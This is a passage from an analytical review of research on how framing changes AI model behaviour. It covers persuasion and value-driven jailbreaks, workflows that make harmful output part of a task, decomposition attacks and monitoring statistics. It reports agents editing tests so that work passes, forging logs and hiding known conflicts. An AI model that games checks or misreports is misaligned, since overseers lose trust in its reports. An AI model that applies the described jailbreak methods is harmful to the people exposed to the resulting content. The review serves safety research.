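The comparison between sentences still holds, because the same detector scored every condition and a difference of 59 to 0 is far too large for chance. The account of what the detector had counted changed between April and November. A large number of trials reduces random error, but a detector that measures looking still doesn't measure cheating. The zeros likewise show only that agents made no flagged calls, not that they would never use a backdoor.

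It is also debatable whether the search was misconduct, because the capture-the-flag sentence told the agent to find a flag, and an agent that looks for one is following its instructions. In a deployed product, the company running the agent normally supplies the system prompt. Mouzouni's results are therefore partly a warning to those companies, which may add a line about checking hidden files just to make an agent thorough.

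The April version contains another reason for caution about single percentages. In an exploratory experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, Mouzouni used openly permissive prompts and left out the instruction to respect rules. The bypass rate was 27% across 30 trials with different tasks, and 97% across 30 trials that repeated one task with similarly permissive wording. Results also varied with the type of shortcut. A secret stored in the container's environment settings, which takes one command to read, yielded flags in 12% of baseline trials and in 68% and 80% under the two game frames. For a flag in a configuration file, the figures were 0%, 2% and 4%.

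### Verified cheating and newer models

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of the ambiguity by planting shortcuts whose use software could verify. Agents played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle with access to a mock file system. A hidden file held the answer the agent was supposed to work out, and the game's source code contained an exploitable bug.

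The experiment covered five models released between September 2025 and May 2026: GPT-5-codex, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-Plus. Telling the agents to follow the rules reduced cheating in every model, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced it further, but some cheating remained. Raising the stakes had little effect, even when the prompt threatened to replace the agent if it lost, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under greater pressure. With 10 games for each combination of model, game and type of wording, the experiment could reveal only fairly large effects.

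*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on models of late 2026. The researchers wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so an honest agent could not pass them all. They told the agents to implement the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that a solution would be accepted once all tests passed. An episode counted as cheating if the agent edited the tests, or if its final code passed the contradictory test after the researchers had restored the original tests. This method measures what the agent did, which Mouzouni's detector could not measure.

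The five main models were all available in September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. In their reasoning, these three recognised the conflict in 95% of episodes, but they clearly disclosed it in only 27%. The prompts varied in pressure (none, repeated failure or a threat of shutdown) and in whether they mentioned a human auditor who would review every change. Neither the pressure nor the mention of an auditor had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons.

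When Ozer and Nti added one more sentence, saying that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it, the models didn't cheat in any of the 280 episodes. Eighty of those episodes involved the two Claude models, which hadn't cheated before, but the other 200 involved five models that had cheated in most of their earlier episodes. The original instructions conflicted, and the added sentence settled which was the actual task. In both this experiment and Mouzouni's, the words that mattered defined the agent's job. But Ozer and Nti's prompts included no puzzle frame, so it is still unknown whether an invitation to search works on these models.

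Ozer and Nti also asked models to choose between an honest option and a shortcut in written dilemmas. Models answering as themselves took the shortcut in 1 case out of 700. When told to assume human impulses such as stress, they took it in 64 out of 700, and each step up in pressure raised the odds of a shortcut by 40%. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in these dilemmas but cheated in most of its coding episodes. A framing effect on a model's stated choices may therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves as an agent.

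### Persuasion and refusal

Researchers at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania tested framing on requests that models sometimes refuse, unlike the coding tasks in the experiments above. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), they asked models for help making regulated drugs and tried seven tactics from the psychology of persuasion.

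For each tactic, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt that did not, matched closely in length, tone and context. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), GPT-5 mini (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025), all with reasoning turned on. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, tactic and prompt version. With three models, six substances, seven tactics and two versions, this made 126,000 conversations. Overall compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the prompts that used a tactic.

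| Tactic | What the prompt added | Control (%) | With tactic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert asks | 25 | 35 |
| Commitment | The model first grants an easier request | 47 | 83 |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity | The user does a favour first | 24 | 31 |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54 | 63 |
| Social proof | Other people do the same | 57 | 76 |
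| Unity | A relative asks | 23 | 45 |

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of model and tactic, and the rise was significant in 19. The results don't establish a ranking of the tactics, because each one depends on a particular choice of words. The control for commitment is also less closely matched than the others. In the published example, the control contains only the request, whereas the persuasive version includes an earlier exchange in which the model has already helped with something similar. That exchange may raise compliance by serving as an example of it, even if the model has no wish to be consistent. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which escalation from innocuous to harmful requests succeeded in 84 to 94% of attempts on average. The opposite approach, making a large request and then retreating to a smaller one,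 was among the weakest.

Compliance with the control prompts, which used no persuasion, ranged from 19% to 57% for the same substances and models. That range is wider than the gap between most tactics and their controls. The scarcity control, for example, resembled a message from one program to another and had a compliance rate of 54%. Much of the effect of wording therefore comes from differences other than the seven tactics, and some of these are closer to task structure than to framing.

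The overall rate also depends on how the researchers selected the requests and graded the answers. They used a pilot to choose substances that models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, so the 16-point rise may not apply to requests that models reliably refuse. A language model graded each answer as no, partial or full compliance, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.73 with those of human raters who checked 70 conversations. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), an article based partly on interviews with the researchers, describes the 35.3% as the share of conversations in which models complied "in some capacity", which suggests that partial answers count.

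An earlier version of the study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger rise, from about 33% to 72%, on GPT-4o mini, a model from July 2024. Some of the earlier requests were milder, such as asking the model to insult the user, so the comparison doesn't establish that newer models resist better. There is some direct evidence of resistance, however, because the researchers told Dolan that compliance plummets when newer models detect a tactic, and that they had to make some appeals less conspicuous. The 51.3% was therefore measured with wording they had adapted to these models.

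Persuasion can also extend over a whole conversation. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user asking a second model for an essay it would normally refuse to write, such as one denying the safety of vaccines. Over five turns, the first model argued that other AI systems accept such requests, or that refusing was a way of controlling knowledge, and it got the essays from several leading models. The persuading model invented some of its own arguments, so the experiment is better evidence that argument can overcome refusal than that any particular argument does.

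### Getting a model to endorse the task

An appeal to morality may work better when the model has to make the appeal itself. In *Safety Guardrails of Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Value-Driven Adversarial Prompting*, Luo, Wei and Li (2026) described a harmful task's supposed benefits, instructed the model to affirm the task's moral value before starting, and added rules that discouraged refusal. They tested this attack on 100 harmful requests with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 Turbo and Qwen3-235B, released between May 2024 and April 2025.

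The full attack succeeded in 91.8% of attempts on average. Removing only the instruction to affirm the task's value reduced the success rate to 63.4%, and removing only the rules reduced it to 59.0%. The rules alone, with the plain harmful request, succeeded in 1.4% of attempts. An older method that argues for compliance without asking the model to agree succeeded in 12.2%.

The effect of removing the affirmation varied between models. Success fell from 81% to 43% on GPT-4o and from 96% to 49% on Qwen3, but only from 97% to 94% on DeepSeek-V3, and it stayed at 98% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Luo and colleagues suspect that the description of benefits was enough for the last two models. The attack also worked on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, but in fewer than half of attempts.

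They attribute the effect to human writing, in which people who call something valuable usually go on to support it. The moral statement resembles the excuses that Yong and Bach found in reasoning models, except that here the user asks for it. The effect also fits the idea of competing objectives. But the experiment cannot separate moral endorsement from agreement in general. A model that has just written a few cheerful sentences about a task has already started to comply, and perhaps any positive opening would have the same effect. To test this, one could replace the moral statement with an equally long and equally positive statement about something else, such as how interesting the task is. Another weakness is that Gemini 2.0 Flash judged every answer, including its own.

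### Why appeals matter for refusals

Mouzouni's prompts also contained moral and social appeals, and most had no detectable effect. Part of the disagreement with Meincke and colleagues is statistical, because they had 9,000 conversations on each side of every comparison, while Mouzouni usually had 50. Four of their seven tactics raised compliance by 10 percentage points or less, and Mouzouni's design would probably have missed effects that small.

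The starting rates also matter. Going from 35.3% to 51.3% roughly doubles the odds of compliance (the ratio of compliant to non-compliant answers). If the same appeal doubled the odds of a behaviour that occurred in 1% of trials, the rate would rise only to about 2%. Models already gave a mix of compliant and non-compliant answers to the Wharton requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 almost never looked for the override file unless something in the prompt suggested it.

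Low starting rates cannot be the whole explanation, however. Three of the main models that Ozer and Nti tested cheated in 65 to 86% of episodes, which left room for movement in either direction, and pressure still had no reliable effect. (An effect as small as the Wharton one for scarcity, 9 points, could have escaped them.)

The remaining difference probably lies in what the appeal is for. In the Wharton conversations, the user asks outright for something the model may refuse, and a respected or familiar person supplies a reason to say yes. Mouzouni's agents had no request to accept or refuse, because nobody had asked them to use the backdoor. A promised bonus makes success more valuable, but unlike a puzzle with hidden clues, it doesn't suggest that success includes searching hidden folders. The one social appeal that seemed to work on Claude Sonnet 4 fits this account, because telling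 the model that other engineers had found shortcuts also told it that there were shortcuts to find. With that appeal, 10 to 16% of trials had flags.

Inviting a search and claiming authority are therefore different kinds of framing, though one sentence can do both. An attacker who claims to have permission for a security test gives a reason to comply and also defines the job as finding weaknesses. Mouzouni's red-team sentence likewise assigned a role and told the agent to find exploits. It produced flags in 18% of trials on o4-mini, but we cannot tell from this design which part was responsible. Separating them would require testing the same task with two prompts, one that grants authority without mentioning anything to find and one that invites a search without granting authority.

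## Experiments that make harmful content part of the task

In the Wharton conversations, the user asked for harmful content outright. A user can also give the model a task that it can complete only by writing harmful content, and leave the model to infer this. The user then asks for help with a broken program or a failed check, and fixing it requires the harmful content.

*Internal Safety Collapse in Frontier Large Language Models* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a harmless example. A program stops with an error because some names are missing from a list it needs. An older chatbot would ask the user what to do. A coding agent reads the error, infers that the program needs more names, makes up some plausible ones and runs the program again. The user never asked for invented names, but a developer who only wants the program to run will usually be glad to have them.

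The habit of reading the error and filling the gap still applies when the missing item is something the model would refuse to write on request. Refusal training may not apply, because it deals mostly with people who ask for harmful things, and here nobody has asked. Chen and colleagues explained the effect of engineering specifications in much the same way, though the task mode here would be debugging or verifying instead of implementing.

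### Hidden requests and supplied text

*The TIP of the Iceberg* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) described an earlier way of using a task to get past a model's safeguards, called a *Task-in-Prompt* attack. The user sets a puzzle, such as a cipher, a riddle or some code to run, and the model produces the prohibited text by solving it. The attack worked on six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. It uses the puzzle as a disguise, whereas Wu and colleagues encoded nothing and set tasks that gave the model a reason to write the content.

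A user can also make harmful text part of a task by supplying it. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine ordinary tasks, such as translating, summarising and explaining, and gave them to nine models. When asked to translate, the models responded harmfully to 51.2% of the texts on average. Qwen3 responded harmfully on an average of 3.9 of the nine tasks per text, compared with 0.2 for Llama 3.

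Chu and colleagues argue that a model should stop when it encounters harmful material in a text it is translating, as the ethical code of one translators' association requires of its members. That standard seems too strict for some honest work, since a court or a content moderator may need the material translated. A translation also adds fairly little to what the user already has, whereas in the experiments by Wu and colleagues the model writes new harmful content itself.

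### Internal Safety Collapse

Wu and colleagues define *Internal Safety Collapse* as a state in which a model keeps generating harmful content while it carries out an otherwise legitimate task. They bring it about with three components:

- The *task* is a piece of professional work, such as testing a classifier.
- The *validator* checks the work and rejects it while something is missing.
- The *data* is the missing content, which the model has to supply.

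If only harmful data will satisfy the validator, the model cannot finish the job without doing what its safety training discourages.

Their benchmark, ISC-Bench, has 53 such workflows in eight fields. Computational biology and computational chemistry account for 26, and the rest come from cybersecurity, pharmacology, epidemiology, clinical genomics, media analysis and AI safety. Each workflow caused a collapse in at least one of the five models used to check it. Wu and colleagues report that no model refused any type of task outright.

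They measured failure rates on only three workflows, all from AI safety and machine learning. The workflows test a classifier that judges whether a chatbot's answers are safe, a detector of toxic language, and software that finds outliers in a collection. Each workflow included 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. GPT-4o scored every response for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning that the response fully carried out the harmful request, counted as a safety failure.

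The four main models came out in late 2025. In the single-prompt form, one message contained the whole task, including the validator's error, and the model replied once. The failure rate averaged 92% across the four models and three workflows. Wu and colleagues also ran 14 earlier jailbreak methods on the same 100 requests. The strongest, CodeChameleon, averaged 51%, and the next strongest 35%. The table gives each model's failure rate, averaged across the three workflows.

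| Model | CodeChameleon | Workflow, single prompt | Workflow, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 88 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 88 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 94 | 77 |
| Grok 4.1 | 52 | 97 | 74 |

The size of the workflows' lead depends partly on the judge. Wu and colleagues also had Qwen3Guard, a separate safety classifier, assess the responses. With this classifier, the workflows averaged 94%, and the strongest earlier method, which was based on persuasion, scored 65%. This reduced the lead from about 40 points to about 30.

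### Chatbots and agents

In the agent-mode tests, Wu and colleagues gave the model files and tools, and told it only to complete the task. It had to find out what was missing, write it and run the validator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 failed about as often as they had with a single prompt, while failure rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 fell by 17 and 22 points.

Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to weaker skills, because Gemini and Grok ranked lower on a coding benchmark. The weaker agents misread the task, tried to install software that was already there, or got stuck on side problems until they ran out of turns. Their explanation is plausible, but a ranking of four models is weak evidence for a general link between skill and failure.

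An agent also gets feedback that a chatbot doesn't. In one log, GPT-5.2 first wrote a harmful text softened with disclaimers and counterarguments. A chatbot would have stopped there, but the agent's task included a check, which failed because the text was not harmful enough. GPT-5.2 reasoned that the disclaimers and counterarguments had caused the failure, and it removed them.

Outright refusal was rare even without tools. Wu and colleagues sampled 600 responses from each of five models outside agent mode and used a language model to classify them. Between 84 and 97% of each model's responses complied in detail. Claude refused 5% of the time and the others less than 2%. Unlike the other models, Gemini often accepted the task but only explained how to finish it, which happened in 12.3% of its responses. Wu and colleagues suspect that Gemini recognised the problem and was faking compliance,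 but a model that misunderstood the request would produce the same kind of answer.

They also suggest that models classify these tasks as routine technical work before any safety consideration takes effect, but they took no internal measurements to test this guess. A harm signal could equally be present and fail to affect the answer, as Chowdhury and colleagues found with roleplay.

### Whether the need has to be plausible

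A model that produces harmful content because the work seems to require it should do so less often when the requirement makes no sense. Wu and colleagues tested this on two models with three versions of the classifier workflow. In the genuine version, the software needs examples of unsafe answers. In the fabricated version, no such software exists. In the unrelated version, the software is real but answers questions about a text, so it has no natural use for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of failures.

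| Model | Genuine | Fabricated | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 94 | 73 |

This test counted scores of 4 as well as 5, so the 97% is not directly comparable with the earlier rates for GPT-5.2. A score of 4 means the response contains prohibited content but doesn't directly fulfil the request.

GPT-5.2 produced harmful content much more often when the software had a plausible need for it. The lower rate for the fabricated program doesn't seem to be because the model was unfamiliar with it and couldn't tell what it required, since the rate was even lower for the unrelated software, which is real. GPT-5.2 apparently used some knowledge of what the software was for.

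DeepSeek-V3.2 failed in 73% of cases even when the software had no use for the content, so the form of the task seems to have been nearly enough to make this model fail. Its 94% failure rate in the fabricated version is harder to interpret because "fabricated" meant different things for the two models. GPT-5.2's task used a software library that doesn't exist, while DeepSeek's was a table to fill in, with no software at all. GPT-5.2's drop from 97% to 43% therefore doesn't measure the same change as DeepSeek's drop from 98% to 94%.

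The first version of the paper, from March 2026, says that fabricated and unrelated tasks "do not trigger" the collapse. The failure rates on those tasks contradict this, at 43% and 23% for GPT-5.2 and 73% for DeepSeek. A genuine need raises the failure rate, by a lot in one model and moderately in the other, but both models also failed without one.

A model's sensitivity to whether a task plausibly needs harmful content also gives limited protection. An honest developer's need comes from their work, but an attacker can choose any task and will pick one that seems to need the content.

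### Task pressure

Wu and colleagues explain their results by *task pressure*, a model's tendency to work towards finishing a task. Researchers attribute this tendency partly to training that rewards verifiable success. It may also explain some failures in ordinary sessions. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) reports that coding assistants have forged logs or data in such sessions to make a job look finished.

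Wu and colleagues picked 100 cases in which a workflow had produced harmful content and asked the model directly for the same data for the same software, without the files or the error message. The model refused 74 of these requests. The files and the error message together clearly made a difference, though this comparison cannot separate their effects. They were not always necessary, since the model did not refuse the other 26 requests.

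Giving GPT-5.2 a larger reasoning budget lowered its failure rate in the classifier workflow only slightly, from 97% to 89%. Its reasoning was mostly about how to complete the task and hardly about whether the content was appropriate. By contrast, the self-jailbreaking models that Yong and Bach studied produced justifications for complying.

Pan, Wu and Yao (2026), in *SafeRedirect*, treat the problem as a conflict between helpfulness *H* and safety *S*. They suppose, informally, that the model chooses the response with the highest value of

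α*H* + (1 − α)*S*,

where α is the weight it gives to helpfulness. To see how this works, let finishing the task score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and let refusing score 0 and 1. Finishing is then worth α and refusing 1 − α, so the model finishes whenever α is above 0.5. Now suppose its instructions explicitly allow it to leave the task unfinished. Refusing becomes a way of following instructions and might score 0.5 for helpfulness, which makes it worth 1 − 0.5α. The model now finishes the task only if α is above about 0.67.

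This is the idea of competing objectives, which Wei and colleagues put forward in 2023. Wu and colleagues say that the idea doesn't cover their finding because it presupposes an adversary. But the conflict is between things developers train a model to do, so it can arise whoever sets the task.

Pan and colleagues tested whether permission to fail matters, though they did not measure α. They wrote a system prompt that told models to let such a task fail, give a fixed refusal and not fill in the missing content. Then they removed one part of the prompt at a time. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses in three models, averaged over the three workflows that Wu and colleagues measured.

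| Instruction | Grok 4.1 Fast | MiniMax M2.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 69.3 | 82.3 |
| Complete | 4.0 | 26.7 | 3.0 |
| Without permission to fail | 49.3 | 40.3 | 19.3 |
| Without the fixed refusal | 81.7 | 40.3 | 2.7 |
| Without the order to leave the content missing | 3.0 | 50.3 | 23.3 |

Permission to fail was the only one of the three parts whose removal made every model less safe, as one would expect if task pressure drives the behaviour. But Grok depended more on the fixed refusal, and the other two models depended more on the order to leave the content missing. When Pan and colleagues replaced the opening condition's description of the situation with a general reference to harmful content, Grok's rate went back up to 90.3%.

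So the instruction may work partly by relieving pressure and partly by telling the model exactly what to do in a situation it recognises. An experiment that gave the model only permission to fail would better separate these effects.

### Short and long coding tasks

Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, tested how surrounding coding work affects models' responses to harmful requests in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs inside a code editor. Between April and June 2026, they tried 204 requests on each of four models from Anthropic and Google, for 816 combinations. The models gave harmful answers in 8 cases when asked directly, 8 when the request was in a data file, and 8 when it took the form of a one-step code fix. Inside a longer coding workflow, for which Kumar and Maple supplied the requests but none of the answers, the models wrote harmful answers in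 all 816 cases.

Two experts rated each of the 816 answers as specific, usable and responsive to the request. Their perfect agreement is less informative than it looks, because they labelled only answers from the long workflow, which included no refusals. The 816 answers were also not independent tests, because a session covered many requests in batches and a model that has answered the first few is likely to continue. The difference between 816 and 8 is still far too large for either problem to explain.

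The code fix is the most useful comparison because it shows that putting a harmful request into code does not by itself overcome refusal in these models. The single prompt used by Wu and colleagues was also mostly code, but it succeeded about nine times in ten. The two experiments used different models and mostly different requests, so the difference could have several causes. One likely cause is that the code fix asked outright for a harmful answer, while Wu and colleagues showed the model a failed check and left it to infer what was missing. If so, leaving the model to make that inference matters more than the number of turns.

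### Models that failed for lack of ability

Wu and colleagues report that newer models fail more consistently than older ones. They gave the classifier workflow to several generations of Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, and counted how often the model filled the gap with harmful content. Qwen2.5 14B did so in 22% of cases and Qwen3 14B, a later model of the same size, in 80%. The smallest models, with under 2 billion parameters, did so in 0 to 6% of cases.

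The earlier models' figures were low mostly because they failed to do the task, for example by explaining how validation works without producing any data, or filled the gap with harmless text, not because they were cautious. Qwen2.5 14B rose from 22% to 96% when given one completed example, and Qwen2 7B rose from 16% to 89% with ten. Models that were withholding harmful content out of caution would probably not have changed so quickly.

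The examples contained harmful content as well as showing how to do the task, which complicates the argument. Other researchers have found that harmful examples can weaken refusal on their own, so some of the rise may come from imitation. Some of the harmless text may also have been a real attempt to avoid harm. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not separate understanding the task from copying the examples.

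Agent evaluations have the same problem. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) measured success by what agents did in an isolated environment. On its text-based tasks, many agents neither refused nor achieved the unsafe goal, which the paper attributes to limited ability. A low attack success rate can therefore rise when a developer releases a more capable model, even if its safety training is no worse.

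Pan and colleagues ran the three workflows on seven leading models with no added protection, and failure rates ranged from 50.0% for GLM-5 to 90.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast. All seven models could do the work at least half the time, so the differences above that level must have causes other than ability, such as how each developer trained its model.

### How far the failure rates hold up

The abstract of the March version reports a "worst-case" average of 95.3%, higher than the 92% figure. Wu and colleagues took the highest failure rate for each of the four models across all workflows and modes, then averaged those rates. The result describes what an attacker could achieve after finding the most effective workflow for each model, and it overstates the effect of any one workflow.

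The judge, GPT-4o, inflated the failure rates somewhat. Human reviewers checked the single-prompt results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and found rates 2 to 12 points lower. Averaged over the three workflows, both models' rates drop from 88% to a little over 80%. The largest correction was for GPT-5.2 in the toxic-language workflow, from 82% to 70%.

The rerun by Pan and colleagues gives a better idea of the uncertainty. They used the same three workflows and 100 requests, but a different model judge, Grok 4.1. A program first tried to extract the harmful content from each response, and a response counted as unsafe only if the extraction succeeded and the judge gave the content the top score. The average unsafe rate across the seven models was 71.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 82.7%, in line with the human check. GPT-5.2's was only 58.7% overall and 20% in the toxic-language workflow.

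Differences in judging and extraction probably explain part of that gap, and the hosted model or the exact prompts may also have differed. Whatever the cause, 58.7% is below the 69% that Wu and colleagues recorded for CodeChameleon on the same model. The claim that these workflows beat every earlier method is therefore much better supported for Claude, where the best earlier method reached 12%, than for GPT-5.2.

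None of these judges tested whether the harmful content would work. This matters most for the 50 workflows without measured failure rates, many of which concern biology or chemistry. For those, the benchmark shows only that at least one model complied with the task. The measured rates come from workflows that produce ordinary prose or code, and they can't be extrapolated to specialised scientific data that a model may not be able to produce correctly.

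The experiments also don't measure how often developers encounter this weakness. Wu and colleagues built the workflows to make models fail and report that each one did so at least once. The collection can therefore show that the weakness exists in many fields, but estimating its prevalence would require taking a sample of real sessions and counting those in which the work called for harmful content.

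### Whether such requests are benign

In the March version of their paper, Wu and colleagues describe the collapse as happening without an attacker. They write in a caption that "no adversarial prompt is used", and in the abstract they warn of a growing vulnerability "even without any deliberate attack". Pan and colleagues adopted this description a month later. In the latest version of their paper, Wu and colleagues instead call the arrangement an "adversarial setup".

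The later description is more accurate. Wu and colleagues chose 100 requests because they were harmful, built them into the work and arranged the check so that only harmful content would pass. The messages contain none of the usual trickery, such as a false identity or encoded text, and the kind of work is legitimate. But the person who set up the task wanted to see harmful output and designed the task to produce it. Of the four cases, this is the disguised attacker. Kumar and Maple's threat model explicitly describes the user as a "human adversary" who has only an ordinary developer's access to the tool.

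Calling these requests benign conflates their wording, the type of work they involve and the sender's purpose. The experiments show that the wording can be ordinary and the work legitimate, but they cannot show that models produce harmful content for people with innocent purposes, because no such people took part.

Some people need this kind of content for innocent reasons. Anyone who tests a detector of toxic language needs toxic language, and a model that refused to write any would be over-refusing. How much they need depends on what they are testing. A few insults are enough to test a toxicity detector, but a safety classifier has to recognise full answers to dangerous requests. In the safety-classifier workflow, the models wrote such answers, including code when the request was for a malicious program. Even there, an honest tester needs text that the classifier should flag, and whether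 the instructions would work rarely matters to the test, though it is what an attacker mainly cares about.

A model could in principle use that difference to supply examples that are recognisably unsafe but useless in practice. This resembles the aim of safe-completion training. Wu and colleagues suggest looking for such safe substitutes, but found that harmless replacements usually fail checks that require unsafe examples.

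They also tried leaving the subject open, so that the model could choose which harmful examples to write. This is probably closer to what an honest tester would ask for, and models almost never refused. But the models could avoid anything they would have refused to write, and the subjects varied from run to run, so we can't infer from the rarity of refusals how much serious harm an honest request of this kind would produce.

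## Dividing a harmful job into harmless-looking requests

In the coding workflows that Wu and colleagues built, the model had access to the whole job, including the harmful part. With *decomposition*, an attacker splits the job into harmless-looking requests, sends them separately and combines the answers elsewhere. The model can then refuse only if one of the requests looks harmful on its own.

Any safeguard that judges one request at a time is limited, because a developer may send exactly the same words as a disguised attacker. Even a better classifier cannot distinguish the two using the request alone, so the safeguard must either deny the developer a legitimate answer or let the attacker complete part of the job.

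### Harm in the combination of answers

A guessing game works the same way. A quizmaster picks one of 1,024 numbers and won't name it, but will answer yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining range. Ten answers together identify the number, although none of them would on its own.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls an attacker who works like this an *inferential adversary*. The attacker succeeds by becoming more confident of a forbidden answer, even if every output is acceptable, whereas an ordinary jailbreak succeeds when the model produces a forbidden output, which an output filter may catch.

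If the adversary's confidence in the correct answer is *p* before the exchange and *p*′ after it, the *impermissible information leakage* is

*p*′ log(*p*′/*p*).

The logarithm reflects how many times larger the adversary's confidence has become, and the factor *p*′ gives little weight to growth that leaves the adversary unsure. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore counts 100 times as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, though both are ninefold increases. With base-2 logarithms, the first answer in the guessing game leaks 0.002 and all ten together leak 10.

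To guarantee safety, a provider has to limit the expected leakage. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most ε, *k* answers leak at most *k*ε plus a term for the dependence between answers. This term is zero if the answers are independent given what the adversary already believed. Otherwise, the answers together may leak more than *k*ε.

Such a guarantee would make the model less useful to honest users. One mechanism that provides it sometimes returns an empty answer at random. Suppose the most revealing answer would leak 1 unit, and the provider wants ten independent answers to leak no more than 1 unit in total. Each answer may then leak only 0.1, so the mechanism must return an empty answer at least nine times in ten, even to honest users. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general trade-off, in which honest users lose most when they want much the same information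 as the adversary.

The guarantee requires the provider to specify the forbidden questions, their answers and what adversaries might already believe. Nobody could do this for all of programming, so the theory is more useful for explaining the problem than for designing a product.

### Combining a capable model with a compliant one

An attacker can also split a job between models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that often doesn't. They gave the capable model the hard but harmless parts of the job and left the easy, harmful parts to the weaker one.

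One of their tests had 300 tasks that each called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Llama 2 70B succeeded on 2% of them from a single prompt, and on 3.3% when it did every part of the divided task itself. Claude 3 Opus succeeded on none either way. Together, the two models succeeded on 43%, so the gain came from combining them, not just from dividing the task. Other pairs gained less. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded on 25.3% alone and 31.3% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw, so these rates are approximate.

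Tests on later models gave similar results. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) defines *misuse uplift* as the success rate of an attack minus the rate a weak model achieves alone. Measuring it requires questions that weak models get wrong and well-guarded models refuse, and only 50 biology questions remained from 4,800 candidates. GPT-5 scored 1.3% when asked directly, 18.7% under the best of four jailbreaks and 50.6% under decomposition. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers were lucky guesses.

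Decomposition helped most against models that refused firmly. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less, and the best jailbreaks scored slightly higher on it than decomposition did (88.7% against 82.0%). Dividing questions that a model would answer directly lowered accuracy, so the extra steps do not explain the gain.

The best evidence for coding agents comes from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), which tested seven agents on 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, messaging and cloud storage. The agents received each task whole, and then as a series of about six smaller requests, with the conversation history cleared after each one. Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3 to 96.4% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split, these six refused at least one request in only 5.5 to 16.6% of tasks. The share of tasks they fully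 completed rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7 and 68.3%, and most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in using the tools.

Three safety classifiers labelled about 97% of the pieces harmless when they saw each piece alone. But the program that divided the tasks also concealed some of the harmful content, so the fall in refusals reflects both the division and the concealment. The experiment does not show how often agents would refuse the pieces if they were worded plainly.

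### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor can combine evidence from several requests. Suppose a user sends ten requests, and attackers are 1.5 times as likely as developers to send each one. If the requests are independent, an attacker is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as a developer to send all ten.

That sounds damning, but the conclusion also depends on how common attackers are. If there is one attacker for every 1,000 developers, the odds after ten requests are

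(1/1,000) × 58 = 0.058,

which is a probability of about 5.5%. It would take 18 such requests to make an attacker more likely than a developer.

"Independent" here means that, among attackers, sending one of the requests doesn't make the others more or less likely, and that the same holds among developers. Real requests are rarely independent, because they tend to be parts of the same project. A developer who asks how to read a log file will probably also ask how to search it. If the ten requests always occur together in both groups, seeing all ten provides no more evidence than seeing the first about whether the sender is an attacker or a developer.

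Dependence between requests can also strengthen the evidence. An attacker may need all ten things, while many developers need one of them but hardly any need all ten. Each further request is then stronger evidence, given the earlier ones, than it would be alone. In the last row of the table, attackers are twice as likely as developers to send each request after the first, given the ones before it.

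| How the ten requests are related | Combined ratio | Chance of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| They always go together in both groups | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| They are independent within each group | 58 | 5.5% |
| Each later one doubles the ratio | 768 | 43% |

For the same ten requests, each equally suspicious on its own, the chance that the sender is an attacker can therefore be anywhere from negligible to nearly 50%. To know which row applies, a provider needs data on which requests real developers send together.

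### Detection within a conversation or account

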